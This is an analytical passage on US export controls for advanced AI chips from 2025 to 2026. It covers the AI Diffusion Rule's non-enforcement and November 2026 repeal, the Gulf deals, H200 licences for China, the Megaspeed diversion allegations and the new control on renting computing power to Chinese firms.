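In the summer of 2025, exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations still applied. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity from May 2025 onward about the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier BIS positions. GAO counted the rule's new license exceptions among the provisions that the announcement had suspended, so companies could not be sure they could still use them.

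The most consequential uncertainty concerned the headquarters test, the license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent. In 2023, BIS had placed it in § 744.23 of the EAR, a section on particular uses and users, and applied it to both the more powerful chips of 3A090.a and the weaker ones of 3A090.b. The AI Diffusion Rule then made the license requirement for the more powerful chips worldwide. A separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers no longer seemed necessary, so BIS folded it into the worldwide requirement in § 742.6. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the worldwide requirement.

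For an H100, the position was as follows.

| Buyer | Rules of 2023 | Text of the AI Diffusion Rule | After May 13, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | no license | license or exception | no license in practice |
| Emirati company in the Emirates | license | license or exception | license, by common understanding |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | license | license | disputed |
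| Chinese company in Beijing | license | license | license |

The common understanding, according to Hawkins, was that BIS would keep enforcing the restrictions on the 45 countries subject to them since 2023. The diversion guidance supports this, since it refers to the old Country Groups as the destinations that need a license. The guidance is less clear about Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS told sellers to find out where a customer's ultimate parent was headquartered and treated a refusal to answer as a red flag, but it did not state that a Chinese parent was enough to require a license.

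If the requirement had lapsed, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would still have faced the old restriction on the weaker chips of 3A090.b, which had never left § 744.23, but not on the most powerful chips on the market. It is hard to believe that anyone intended that result. But exporters have to follow the regulations and the agency's public statements, and neither plainly ruled that result out.

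On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 requirement still applied to the more powerful chips when the buyer was a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country without controls of its own. BIS reasoned that its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered this requirement because the requirement was older than the rule. BIS was therefore enforcing a single paragraph of § 742.6 against some buyers but not others. For example, a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba needed a license to buy a server with advanced NVIDIA chips, while a Malaysian-owned company could buy the same server without one.

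The 2025 announcement gives this reading some support, because BIS complained there about "new requirements" and the headquarters requirement was not new. But Kessler's instruction was not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and he made no exception for the paragraph that now contained the older requirement.

### The dispute over whether a gap had existed

The guidance came two days after the date on "The floodgates have quietly opened", an unsigned memo circulating in Washington. According to Hawkins's sources, people outside the administration wrote it. The memo argued that Chinese companies could now legally buy the most advanced AI chips in most countries other than China. It also alleged, without offering evidence, that BIS had confirmed this to one company in a written advisory opinion in the spring of 2026. A BIS official called the allegation false. Asked about other written communications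 to the same effect, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

Administration officials disagreed about what their own policy had been. Some believed that the decisions of May 2025 had made such sales legal until the guidance appeared. The BIS official told Hawkins that there had never been a loophole and that anyone who shipped chips to a Chinese firm without a license had broken the law. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* agreed with BIS on the law but said that "industry-wide confusion" had left room for inadvertent violations.

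BIS had the better legal argument. Section 742.6 required a license for every destination throughout the period, and a press release cannot amend the EAR. GAO had said the same about the AI Diffusion Rule less than three weeks earlier. But by that argument, an unlicensed shipment to an ordinary Malaysian customer was also a violation unless it qualified for an exception, and BIS had publicly promised to ignore such violations. Exporters needed to know which violations BIS would punish, and for a year BIS had not told them clearly.

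It is much harder to say how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters cite one unnamed industry source who estimated hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

NVIDIA could not have made these sales directly, because the Commerce Department had imposed a separate license requirement on the company by letter. AMD, its main American competitor, also faced restrictions. But other firms usually assemble the chips into servers and sell the servers, and the memo's argument applied to those firms. An NVIDIA spokesperson said the company's partners had always acted as though no loophole existed. Some companies applied for licenses to ship advanced NVIDIA chips to Alibaba in Malaysia,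 which suggests they thought the requirement still applied. Other sellers may have concluded otherwise, but the public evidence does not show how many did.

BIS also made a concession that fits awkwardly with its claim that the rules had always been clear. General Prohibition 10, which BIS had also used against Huawei's chips, could forbid a data center to keep using or servicing chips it had received in violation of the EAR. BIS told "bona fide operators of data centers" that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator. The law firm Hogan Lovells understood the concession to cover data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS did not extend the concession to sellers and instead referred them to the procedure for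 reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig thought might signal closer enforcement.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House panel on China, praised BIS for closing a loophole, although the agency said it had never existed. Warren and Andy Kim, both Democratic senators, criticized the administration for policies that might have opened it. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global chip supply chain, Liu reported, even though trade lawyers considered the guidance a clarification. Chinese companies had by then turned to data centers in Southeast Asia for computing power they could not get at home. The guidance affected those that wanted to own advanced hardware there but did not stop them from renting it.

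The guidance also did not address a second possible gap, which concerned factories that make chips for other companies. Under the foundry due diligence rule, a separate January 2025 measure, manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. That classification matters only if another provision requires a license. For Chinese customers outside the restricted countries, that provision was the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had arguably nullified the foundry rule. The concern had a precedent in a 2024 case in which TSMC made millions of processors for a company that passed them to Huawei. The BIS official also denied that this second gap existed, and said the agency was considering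 further guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 that the rule "has never been enforced." Less than six months earlier, BIS had told exporters that it was enforcing a paragraph of that rule, which contained the headquarters requirement, against Chinese-owned buyers. Both statements can be true only if the requirement still counted as a rule from 2023, even though it had moved to a paragraph that BIS rewrote in 2025.

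## Eighteen months without a successor rule

Between May 2025 and November 2026, sellers of advanced chips operated mainly under the 2022 and 2023 export controls. The administration negotiated large sales with individual governments, and in January 2026 it began considering licenses for certain chips bound for China. It also drafted two successors to the AI Diffusion Rule, one narrow and one worldwide, but issued neither.

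### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses for advanced chips since October 2023, which gave Washington leverage. Agreements with both countries took shape during President Trump's trip to the Gulf in May 2025, the same week BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Both governments agreed to invest in the United States. Saudi Arabia also had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

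Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the general idea to Congress in June 2025, saying that allies could buy AI chips as long as approved American companies operated both the data center and its cloud service. The AI Diffusion Rule had also favored American operators and asked governments for assurances, but its quotas were public and applied to every country in the middle group. The Gulf terms were negotiated privately, so another government could not look up what terms it would have to meet for a similar quantity of chips. Tom's Hardware points out another difference: the AI Diffusion Rule never required buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure.

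Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned in May 2025 that case-by-case bargaining would lead either to a licensing logjam or to "lopsided deals" that traded valuable technology for illusory concessions. The investment pledges are the part of the Gulf agreements most open to this criticism, because a promise to build in the United States has no effect on the risk that chips end up in China, whereas a government's assurance about guarding a data center can lower it.

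This kind of bargaining also depended on an existing license requirement. A Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy advanced chips without a BIS license, so Washington had little to withhold from the two countries where officials were most worried about smuggling.

### Licenses for the H200 in China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The government would take a 25 percent fee, according to Pillsbury. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP, 15,832. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026.

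Case-by-case review of license applications was open to chips that met two performance limits, as set out in the Federal Register (2026):

- a TPP below 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second

BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips exceed those limits. BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. That made it harder for NVIDIA to design a new chip just under the limits, as it had done with the A800 and H800.

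Several conditions protected American buyers. The exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for American orders. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau also could not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since it went on sale. If those customers had received 600,000 H200s, for example, at most 300,000 could go to China and Macau.

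Other conditions dealt with the chips' use after delivery. The exporter had to confirm that they were not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, describe the recipient's physical security, and submit its procedures for screening customers. If the recipient rented out computing power, BIS wanted a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A cloud provider needed BIS's approval to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. BIS imposed this condition through individual licenses while it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's general control on model weights.

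An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips matched the application. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States on the way to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a presidential proclamation from the same week that put a 25 percent tariff on imports of covered advanced chips intended for customers outside the United States. Routing the chips through the United States let the government collect its fee as an import tariff, which was legally safer than an export charge because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

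The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS might therefore approve H200s for an Alibaba data center in Hangzhou but would normally refuse them for one in Malaysia. BIS did not explain the difference. The rule also amended § 742.6 of the EAR but left the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement in that section.

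BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Sales started slowly. In early March 2026, three months after Trump's announcement, Alper and Nellis reported that national security requirements had held up the shipments and might lead China to abandon the purchases.

China had its own reasons to hesitate. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from a technology and security think tank, notes that Beijing could approve imports selectively or make companies buy domestic chips alongside them. The memo concludes that H200 sales would ease Chinese developers' shortage of computing power in the short term but would not keep them dependent on American designs, because the policy did not appear to slow China's effort to build its own. It also describes the conditions as hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. That objection is strongest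 for the rules on remote users and model weights. The laboratory test is much easier to police because it takes place in the United States before the chips are exported.

### The draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand (Free Malaysia Today, *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand*, 2025). Officials planned to issue the new controls when they formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and to keep the existing restrictions on China and the countries added in 2023.

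The draft softened the change for established companies. For a few months after publication, firms headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a license. Exemptions would also have protected the supply chain, because many chipmakers send their products to Southeast Asia for packaging, which encloses each chip in a protective case. The draft did not set security conditions for American chips in overseas data centers, an issue that mattered especially in the Gulf. Bloomberg's sources called the draft far from a comprehensive replacement.

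The concern about smuggling had some basis. Trade data showed a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia, though this could also reflect legitimate construction, since companies such as Oracle were building large data centers there. Prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with defrauding customers about the final destination of servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained advanced NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA was not a subject of the case, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion.

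BIS never issued the rule, and the reasons remain unclear. Ten days after the report, Malaysia announced its own permit requirement for trade in advanced American chips, which may have weakened the case for American action. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, still considered Malaysia a high-risk transshipment point in October. In a letter to Lutnick, Cotton (2025) credited Malaysian officials with cracking down and urged the department to help them screen data center investors and to test technology that would make smuggling harder. Trade negotiations may also have contributed. The Wire China (2025) wrote in September that export controls had become leverage in the second Trump administration's trade negotiations, but this was a general observation and did not explain what happened to the Malaysia draft.

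### The worldwide draft of early 2026

The second draft went much further. On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as pending, and the Commerce Department asked other agencies for comments. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, wherever the buyer was. Alper and Nellis saw a document that set conditions that increased with the size of the installation.

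| Size of installation | Condition under the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept them from being linked into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly also visits from US export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Possibly investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

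Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft would have required licenses worldwide, with lighter requirements for small orders. But it gave close allies no special treatment, so a large French or Japanese buyer would have faced the same steps as an Emirati one. It also did not cover exports of model weights.

The Commerce Department rejected any comparison with Biden's rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to formalize the approach of the Gulf agreements. Saif Khan, the former Biden official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion and secure the largest supercomputers. But he considered its license requirements too broad and worried that the administration would use them as leverage against allies. The investment condition supports that concern, since it would have applied to the largest buyers regardless of how trustworthy they were.

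The department withdrew the draft on March 13, fifteen days after the White House office had listed it. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine American dominance in AI with national security. That is the best available explanation, though its source was no longer in government. Three days later, the department invited industry groups to propose complete packages of American AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). This promotional program could go ahead without a decision on who should need a license.

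Companies had to plan data centers without knowing which countries the next draft would cover. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* describes how some firms held back investment for fear that a later rule would strand it, while others hurried to build before U.S. policy changed. Southeast Asia still attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025, so the lack of a rule does not seem to have stopped construction there and may have brought some of it forward.

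### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud provider that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, was among the companies that grew quickly in this period. It started as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its current name in March 2023. Its total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA.

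Much of Megaspeed's known business was compatible with the rules of the time. It rented computing power to Chinese companies, which BIS did not regard as an export. Its registered owner from November 2023 was a Singaporean businessman, so on paper it had no Chinese parent and could receive chips in Singapore or Malaysia without a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Singaporean buyer would have needed a license or special status for anything beyond about 1,700 H100s a year, and $12 billion buys far more than that. BIS would at least have had to examine the company before approving such purchases.

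The more serious allegation is that some of the chips physically went to China. The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026, citing US intelligence sources, that officials suspected Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, of steering chips there and of working for Chinese intelligence. The Financial Times later described an alleged smuggling network that moved chips through several Southeast Asian countries and sold them in China at several times their original price. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) summarizes both newspapers' reporting and notes that nobody yet knows exactly how the chips allegedly reached China, or how many did.

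Official investigations had not confirmed the allegations by mid-November. Singapore had opened an inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities suspected Alice Huang had understated her role at Megaspeed, but concluded they had too little evidence of a crime. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy, and Beijing rejected the claim. Megaspeed said it ran a "legitimate and lawful business", had cooperated with BIS inspections and had hired outside lawyers to investigate, and that Huang had left in August 2025.

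Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, later said that chips had gone through Singapore to other countries, where his government could not investigate everything that happened. His statement gives the allegations of diversion to China some indirect support but doesn't prove them.

On November 12, Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. NVIDIA's board reinstated him on November 23, and Trump said the government had "no reason to believe" that his return endangered national security. Within hours, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. That is a lower standard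 than finding that they had already diverted chips.

### The dispute within the administration

The reports about Megaspeed turned attention to the Commerce Department. On November 11, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported, citing sources, that Trump had approved action on chip diversion three times and that Lutnick had stalled it. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former department officials alleged that it had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

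Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made part of the disagreement public on November 13, when he said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge of the decision, had not. Trump described the dispute as between an official who wanted to be friendly with China and one who wanted "a blowup". He said that both positions were acceptable and that he had no plans to replace Lutnick.

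BIS announced the November 2026 rule on Monday, November 16, three days after Bessent's remarks. Trump left for Asia the same day, with Lutnick in his delegation. The Commerce Department said the National Security Council had directed the release. Trump was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on Thursday, November 19, the day the rule formally took effect. Tang (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that it would be their third meeting of the year, during a fragile trade truce.

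Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the NVIDIA scandal. The first version of Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) described the department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down". A later version, published under the same title by AsiaOne (2026), replaced that judgment with a reference to growing scrutiny. Reuters observed that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meetings with Beijing, which suggests that the rule may have been meant to strengthen his negotiating position.

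No official has publicly confirmed that either the scandal or the summit determined the date. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. The rule is 132 pages long, which would be a lot to write in the 18 days after the first New York Times report, and two of the five countries it singles out were already in the July 2025 draft. Trump's third reported approval of a crackdown came about a week before Jensen Huang resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted that decision, though it may have made further delay harder to defend.

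The summit is a less convincing explanation. A negotiator can offer to withdraw a threatened restriction, but this one was already taking effect, and Bessent's remarks suggest a long-running domestic dispute. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, saw the rule as part of a longer shift in opinion. She told Reuters that NVIDIA and Jensen Huang had been leading advocates of selling chips to China, and that the revelations had called their argument into question. She expected the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would.

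## What the November 2026 rule repealed and what it kept

The BIS press release on the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday, November 15. The next day, the text went on public inspection, where the Federal Register displays documents before publishing them. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on Thursday, November 19, and took effect that day. The sixtieth day after publication is a federal holiday, so BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

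Companies had three days to comply after seeing the text, compared with four months for the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, a conditional 30-day savings clause protects some shipments already on their way, and data centers that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

### Taking effect without prior comment

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments on it and then usually wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, exempts BIS from these steps. It also exempts export control rules from the usual provisions for challenging an agency in court, so a company can't easily sue BIS for failing to consult it. The Congressional Review Act still applies, so Congress can use that law's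 special procedures to reject the rule.

The same exemption applies to repeals, so BIS could have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule at any time after May 2025 without asking for public comments. The rulemaking procedure therefore does not explain the eighteen-month delay.

Comments can still lead to changes, as they did with TPP in 2023. But BIS has no deadline for responding, and it never issued a final version of the AI Diffusion Rule.

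### Who wrote the rule

In the press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies do not usually credit their own regulations to others, and BIS did not explain the wording.

The statement has no legal effect. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes the Secretary of Commerce to issue such rules, and the published document names BIS as the issuing agency and refers questions to BIS staff. The rule also lets the commerce secretary add countries to its new license requirement after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and it mentions no role for the Treasury.

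Read literally, the phrase means that officials outside the Commerce Department both ordered the rule and drafted it. It is easy to believe that they ordered it, because Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly criticized the department's inaction on Megaspeed two days before the date on the press release. It is harder to believe that they drafted all of it, because the rule edits ten parts of the EAR, and Treasury or White House staff are unlikely to have managed that without BIS specialists. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, repeats only that BIS acted at those officials' direction.

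The wording probably reflects the dispute within the administration. The Commerce Department may have wanted to distance itself from a measure its secretary had reportedly stalled, or the White House may have wanted to credit the officials who had pushed for it. The agency that companies have to ask about the text attributes it to others.

### The deleted provisions

Morrison Foerster's description, that BIS removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule, is more accurate than the new rule's summary, in which BIS wrote that it was formally rescinding the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. BIS had planned a partial repeal since 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes an entry from the 2025 official list of planned regulations, where BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework. That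 entry was for the worldwide draft that the department withdrew in March 2026.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter article, lists the deletions section by section. The table below combines that list with Morrison Foerster's account of what BIS kept.

| Provision of the AI Diffusion Rule | Place in the EAR | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
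| Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips | § 742.6 | Replaced by a list of destinations |
| License Exception AIA (close allies) | § 740.27 and Supplement No. 5 to part 740 | Deleted |
| License Exception LPP (small orders) | § 740.29 | Deleted |
| Country allocations | § 742.6 | Deleted |
| ECCN 4E091 (model weights) and its license requirement | Part 774 and § 742.6 | Deleted |
| Definition of model weights | § 772.1 | Deleted |
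| Foreign direct product rule for model weights | § 734.9(l) | Deleted |
| Red flag for cloud providers (No. 28) | Supplement No. 3 to part 732 | Deleted |
| Ceilings and geographic shares for validated end users | Part 748 | Deleted |
| License Exception ACM (manufacturing) | § 740.28 | Kept |
| Worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | § 734.9(h) | Kept |

The worldwide license requirement was the most important deletion, because most of the other chip provisions existed to soften it or to ration the licenses it made necessary. A German bank buying H100s for a data center in Frankfurt no longer needs a license, so it no longer needs AIA or has to sign AIA's certification, which included a promise not to rent chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The new remote-access control overlaps with that promise, but it applies to customers from China and other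 embargoed countries rather than to outsiders generally.

Deleting LPP had a different effect in countries that still need licenses, where it removed an exemption but left the license requirement in place. A hospital in the United Arab Emirates could have used LPP to buy a few H100s without applying to BIS. It now has to apply even for one, as it did under the 2023 rules.

Without country allocations, licenses for the Emirates no longer count against a published national total. BIS can approve more or fewer chips than the old quota allowed, and other governments have no figure to compare their own treatment with.

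BIS removed the model-weights control completely. It no longer treats the weights of the model that the French company trains in France on NVIDIA chips as a product of those chips, so the company can send them to a customer in India without checking whether it needs a license under 4E091. An American developer can do the same with a closed model of any size. The EAR's general restrictions on weapons-related uses and on companies on the Entity List still apply, regardless of how much computation went into the model.

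BIS intended the old control to prevent the theft of model weights. The new rule instead addresses access to the computing power that companies need to train and run advanced models. This can slow a Chinese developer trying to build its own model, but it does not protect the weights of an American model stored in a foreign data center. The closest substitute for the old control is a condition BIS set in January 2026 for H200 licenses, which restricts cloud providers in China from passing on weights trained on those chips.

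### The data center validated end-user program

The validated end-user program is the least clear part of the repeal because its data center version came from two rules. BIS created that version in a separate final rule in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule then split it into universal and national statuses, each with caps. BIS also created codes for the two kinds of application, C76 and C77, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

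Gayed describes the change once as the end of the caps and once as the removal of the whole data center framework from § 748.15. If BIS removed only the 2025 additions, a data center in the Emirates could still apply for approval under the 2024 program, without a fixed cap, but if BIS removed the whole framework, the data center's suppliers would need ordinary licenses.

BIS's description of the repeal favors the narrower reading, under which the 2024 program survives. BIS wrote that it was rescinding the worldwide license requirement and other changes "implemented by the AI Diffusion rule", and the 2024 program was not one of those changes. But the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten § 748.15 so extensively that deleting the new text would not automatically restore the old text. Judging from BIS's description alone, the program probably survives, but an operator that wants to rely on it should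 check the amended section first.

### License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing

The November 2026 rule kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which lets private companies move chips between countries to develop, produce or store them. Morrison Foerster noted in an earlier alert that neither the recipient nor its owner may be headquartered in a restricted country. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that BIS did not intend ACM to cover any final use that involves training AI models. A factory can therefore use ACM to receive chips for assembly into servers, but a data center can't use it to receive the finished servers.

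ACM is still needed without a worldwide license requirement because the new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and many chipmakers send their products to Southeast Asia for packaging. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends a chip to a Malaysian plant for packaging before it goes to a buyer in Germany. Without an exception, the exporter would need a license for the shipment to Malaysia, even though the chip will not stay there. ACM allows this shipment if the plant is Malaysian-owned, but not if its parent company is Chinese. The same problem arises with shipments to Vietnam, which have needed licenses since 2023.

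Keeping ACM also ended the doubt over whether manufacturers could still use it after May 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that the foundry due diligence rule, also from January 2025, narrowed the original scope of both AIA and ACM.

### The worldwide foreign direct product rule

The second major provision that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept is the foreign direct product rule that brings advanced chips made in Taiwan under the EAR. The *AI Diffusion Rule* version of this provision, § 734.9(h), has a product test, which includes how the maker used American technology, and a destination test. Until January 2025, the destination test covered the restricted Country Groups and companies based in D:5 or Macau. The *AI Diffusion Rule* extended it to the whole world, and BIS kept that extension.

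The new controls depend on the extended product rule. If BIS had returned to the 2023 wording, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil could have fallen outside the EAR, and the new license requirement for Brazil would not have applied to it. The remote-access control reaches further, covering data centers in any country. BIS would have had to extend the product rule again for these controls to work on chips made abroad.

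A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. A German company can receive H100s from Taiwan without one, but American law still applies to the chips after delivery. If the company later sells them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Ireland, it needs a license. BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing but kept the worldwide jurisdiction it was based on.

### The restored country requirements

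The worldwide license requirement had absorbed the main destination control on China, so BIS could not delete it without restoring that control. The November 2026 rule restores the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds the five new countries to the same part of § 742.6. For the more powerful chips, this largely returns the law to what it was in October 2023. Exports of these chips to Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and China again need licenses because of the groups those countries belong to. The weaker chips of 3A090.b had stayed under the old list, so exporters now apply the same geographic rule to an H100 and a less powerful chip.

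The restoration gave existing practice a clearer basis in the regulation. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) notes that BIS had to remind exporters in May 2026 about the older requirements that its informal rescission had left in place. An exporter to the Emirates can now find the obligation there, without working out which part of a worldwide rule BIS still meant to enforce.

In the preamble, BIS also repeated its May 2026 position on the headquarters test. That does not settle whether sellers who understood the rules differently broke the law during the previous year.

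### What the repeal changed in practice

Most buyers in Europe, India and Japan had been buying chips without licenses before the repeal on November 19 and could continue to do so. The repeal reduced their legal risk. Until then, the old rule was still in force, although BIS had promised to ignore it, and Pillsbury had described companies as making "risk-based decisions" about it. Cautious companies no longer have to decide how far to trust a promise made in a press release.

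The repeal is also harder to reverse than the decision not to enforce the rule, because a later administration would now have to write a new one. That is less of an obstacle for BIS than for most agencies, since BIS can issue a worldwide license requirement without taking comments first.

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and does not by itself change the law that applied to earlier shipments, such as a sale in 2025. BIS has written that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so it is very unlikely to pursue an unlicensed sale to an ordinary Malaysian buyer. Sellers to Chinese-owned companies do not have that reassurance, because BIS maintains that their obligations date from 2023 and never lapsed.

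The repeal probably did not free many chips for sale. The country allocations had never stopped an order, no cloud company had been forced to keep half its chips in the United States, and no developer had needed a license to move model weights. Gayed calls the rule "one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy". That is a defensible description of the text BIS deleted, but it is misleading about the effect on business, because the deleted requirements had no practical force and the new ones applied immediately. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent had bought H100s without a license even though the regulations required one worldwide. It needed a license from the day BIS repealed that worldwide requirement.

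## The new control on renting computing power to Chinese companies

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese AI developer that needed a license to buy a single H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia or Norway without a license. BIS had restricted most ways such a company could own advanced chips abroad, but it did not regard renting them as an export. The November 2026 rule adds a section to the EAR, § 744.24, that restricts large rentals without formally changing that position.

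### Why renting fell outside the controls

The position comes from a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion on how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, where many separate machines share one job. According to Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity in these ways was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS treated hosted software similarly. A foreign user could run a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

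This position made sense for regulations that control items, since renting out a chip doesn't move it. But BIS adopted it long before it controlled AI chips, and after October 2022 it meant that a Chinese company could train a model in Singapore on hardware that BIS would have refused to ship to China. BIS's May 2025 warning covered only training connected to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

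Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. Tang reported that Lawler told Congress the existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. By then, senators had also made proposals, including one to let Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China.

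The bill would still matter after the rule. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power mainly over items that leave the United States or move between or within other countries. Without the bill, BIS needs an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer before it can require a license. The bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could regulate a rental directly.

### Controlling the chip to limit the rental

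Section 744.24 therefore applies to the chip. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will be used in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. D:5 includes Russia, Iran and Cuba as well as China. "Chinese customers" below means everyone the control covers, because China has by far the most companies looking for this much computing power.

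The control applies to the chips in 3A090, the servers in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

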